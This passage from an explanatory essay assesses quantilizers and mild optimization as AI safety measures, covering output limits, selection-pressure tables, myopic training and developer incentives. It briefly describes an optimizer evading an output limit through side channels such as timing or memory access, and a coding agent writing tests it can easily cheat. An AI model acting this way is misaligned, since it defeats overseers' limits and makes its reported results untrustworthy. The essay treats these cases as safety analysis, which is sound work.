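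If the two designs are equivalent, a quantilizer has the same weaknesses as an output limit. A few bits may be too few to solve a hard problem, and a message long enough to solve one may be long enough to cause harm. A capable optimizer may also find a channel that the limit doesn't cover, such as the timing of the password machine's replies.

The first direction requires short programs to be common in the base distribution, which depends on how the distribution encodes strategies. This is almost guaranteed if the AI's output is random code, but it is a strange assumption for a robot. Nearly all random motor commands leave a humanoid robot twitching on the floor, so it would need an extremely small q just to make coffee. The argument's defenders reply that some random movements would walk the robot to a computer and type in a short program, after which its other movements wouldn't matter.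 That may be enough for a mathematical equivalence, but nobody would choose such a base distribution for a useful robot.

With a human-like base distribution, the second direction still works but means something different. Suppose people steering the robot with a joystick make coffee half the time. A 0.25-quantilizer trained on their attempts always makes coffee, if the proxy ranks successes above failures. The equivalent system is an imitator of people plus an optimizer that supplies two bits, enough to choose among four imitated attempts. There is about a 94% chance that at least one of the four succeeds. The two bits don't have to specify how to make coffee, because the imitator learned that from people's attempts.

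Thirty bits are enough to pick the best of a billion designs by competent engineers, but far too few to describe a new engine from scratch. The equivalence therefore limits how much a quantilizer can add to human work, though the result can still be useful.

The first direction fails for a human-like distribution, which is good for safety. On a Unix computer, an eight-character command can erase all of a user's files. A system that limits only message length allows that command. A 0.1-quantilizer trained on the work of careful administrators would type it at most ten times as often as they do.

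Two systems with the same outputs can also carry different risks because they work differently inside. A powerful optimizer limited to two bits might look for a way around the limit, perhaps by accessing memory in a pattern that changes neighboring data. A program that draws four attempts and ranks them has much less opportunity to do this.

### Tasks that need only a little selection

Many jobs don't require a one-in-a-billion plan. Suppose the value of a worker's output follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20% of the average, and the proxy measures that value correctly. The table compares the gain from using a quantilizer for this job with its chance of solving the earlier problem.

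| q | Average gain on the ordinary job | Chance of finding the one-in-a-billion plan | Largest increase in hidden harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 35% | 1 in 100 million | 10 times |
| 0.01 | 53% | 1 in 10 million | 100 times |
| 0.001 | 67% | 1 in a million | 1,000 times |
| 1 in a billion | 123% | nearly certain | 1 billion times |

The mildest of these settings gives more than a quarter of the strictest one's gain on the ordinary job, and its limit on harm is 100 million times tighter. But it achieves almost nothing on the rare-plan problem.

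Some recent evidence suggests that modest limits reduce performance only slightly when a model already gets many answers right. With the strongest reward models, Huang and colleagues' capped sampling method did about as well as best-of-n on grade-school math. In Aouad and colleagues' model, setting the limit where the preference data run out does not reduce true reward.

Reinforcement learning for reasoning provides evidence on the other side. Some developers weakened or dropped the KL penalty, which suggests that keeping the model close to its starting point would have reduced performance, though it doesn't show by how much. Some of the extra movement away from the starting model may also be wasted, because the algorithms that Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested fell far short of the theoretical limit.

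*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* predicts that satisficers and quantilizers will lose significant performance because they restrict an agent's planning everywhere, including where more optimization would be harmless. It also predicts that their benefits are unlikely to justify this loss. These are judgments rather than measurements, and the paper notes that most designs for limiting optimization remain untested in frontier systems.

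The exception it names is myopic training with approval feedback, which limits how far ahead training rewards an agent for planning. Suppose a coding agent writes tests and then writes code to pass them. If the final pass rate rewards both steps, the agent can learn to write tests that are easy to cheat. Under myopic training, the agent learns to write tests from an overseer's rating of how useful they look, and the later code's score has no effect. The agent can still optimize hard within each step, but training no longer rewards it for preparing a cheat in advance. The agent may also miss good long-term plans whose early steps the overseer doesn't appreciate. If a restriction like this prevents most harmful exploits with less loss of performance, developers have less reason to use a quantilizer.

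Mild optimization is probably most useful for routine work such as painting cars, answering customers or maintaining ordinary software. People do these jobs well fairly often, and somewhat better results are worth having. A commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* similarly describes the suitable cases as those where the training distribution is safe and the task doesn't need much filtering.

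A mild optimizer is least useful for tasks nobody knows how to do. Marklund and colleagues argue that these tasks are the great promise of superintelligence. A designer could reward an AI for curing cancer without knowing the cure, but an imitator would have no examples to copy. Marklund and colleagues' proof that a little optimization pressure helps offers little reassurance here, because it only compares the system with an uninformed policy. A system can do better than that policy and still do worse than a human worker.

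Some searches for rare answers don't need mildness. A mathematician who wants a formal proof can let an AI search as hard as it can if a reliable program checks every step of the proof and the AI can't affect the checker. In other tasks mildness can't help, because every plan that scores well also does serious harm that the score doesn't reflect. Choosing at random among those plans is no safer than choosing the highest-scoring one, so the designer needs a better proxy.

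### Could a mild system help make later AI safer?

A limited system could still be very valuable if it helped people through a dangerous period. Yudkowsky argues that an AI built for limited tasks doesn't need to be as powerful as possible. It can ask its users when a request is ambiguous, and it shouldn't acquire more resources than the job requires. If the users can find a pivotal task, one valuable enough to change the whole situation, getting an AI to do it safely may be easier than teaching an AI everything people value.

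Taylor asked what such a task could be. She wanted to know how an organization with access to superintelligent AI could use a conservative agent, such as a quantilizer, to drastically reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe), for example by shutting down rogue AI projects. She thought that working out which capabilities the situation requires would help people see whether a conservative agent can provide them.

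Her example looks difficult for a quantilizer. Ordinary workers almost never shut down a rogue AI project, so successful plans would be rare in a base distribution made from their work. Records of skilled hackers or military planners would contain more useful plans, but also more dangerous ones. As in the table of base distributions, using these records could raise the chances of both a successful plan and a dangerous one, leaving the risk per success unchanged.

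Helping with safety research seems more suitable. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* says that alignment research will need AI assistance to keep up if AI progress accelerates a lot. Much of this research is work people already do, such as running experiments, looking for bugs and testing models for bad behavior. A mild system could do more of it, or do it somewhat better, and the results could help people build safer successors. But if progress depends on an idea almost no researcher would have, a mild system probably won't supply it.

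Developers can also get more work from a mild system by running many copies. This adds no selection pressure to any single job, but the risks accumulate, so a setting that seems very cautious for one assistant may be too risky for a whole industry. If a human worker causes a disaster once in a trillion jobs, a 0.1-quantilizer causes one at most once in 100 billion. A million copies that each do 100 jobs a day could then have up to a 31% chance of causing a disaster within a year, compared with about 4% for plain imitation on the same scale.

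### Would developers keep the pressure low?

Competition gives developers a reason to reduce q even when that is bad for everyone else. Suppose an average job is worth $1,000 and a human worker causes a $10 billion disaster once in a billion jobs. By the bell-curve table, a firm that reduces q from 0.1 to 0.001 earns about $320 more per job. The upper bound on the chance of a disaster rises from one in 100 million to one in a million, so the expected harm could rise by as much as $9,900 per job. If the firm is worth only $100 million, it can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss rises by at most $99. The firm therefore profits from a change that could cost society about 30 times what the firm gains.

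Customers may push in the same direction, because they see better results on every job and will probably never see the disaster. Full liability would change the firm's decision in this example if the firm had to carry enough insurance. But insurance does little about a disaster so large that nobody is left to pay or collect on a claim.

Restraint by most developers may also matter little if even one developer doesn't exercise it. Suppose 99 developers run mild systems, each with a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a global disaster in a year, and another runs a system with a 5% chance. The combined risk is about 5.1%. If the 99 developers switched off their systems, it would fall only to 5%. Further restraint by the careful developers would therefore reduce the risk much less than getting the last one to accept a limit.

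If that can't be done, the mild systems might have to protect people from the unrestrained one. In a discussion of Yudkowsky's list of open problems, a commenter says that AIs that stick closely to approved examples would be at a significant disadvantage against agents without this restriction. The same is probably true of quantilizers, at least in a direct contest. An opponent that searches hard may find a rare weakness that ordinary defenders overlook, while a mild system mostly builds the defenses that good human defenders would build. The mild system could still win if more computing power, earlier access or control of the physical machines made up for its weaker search.
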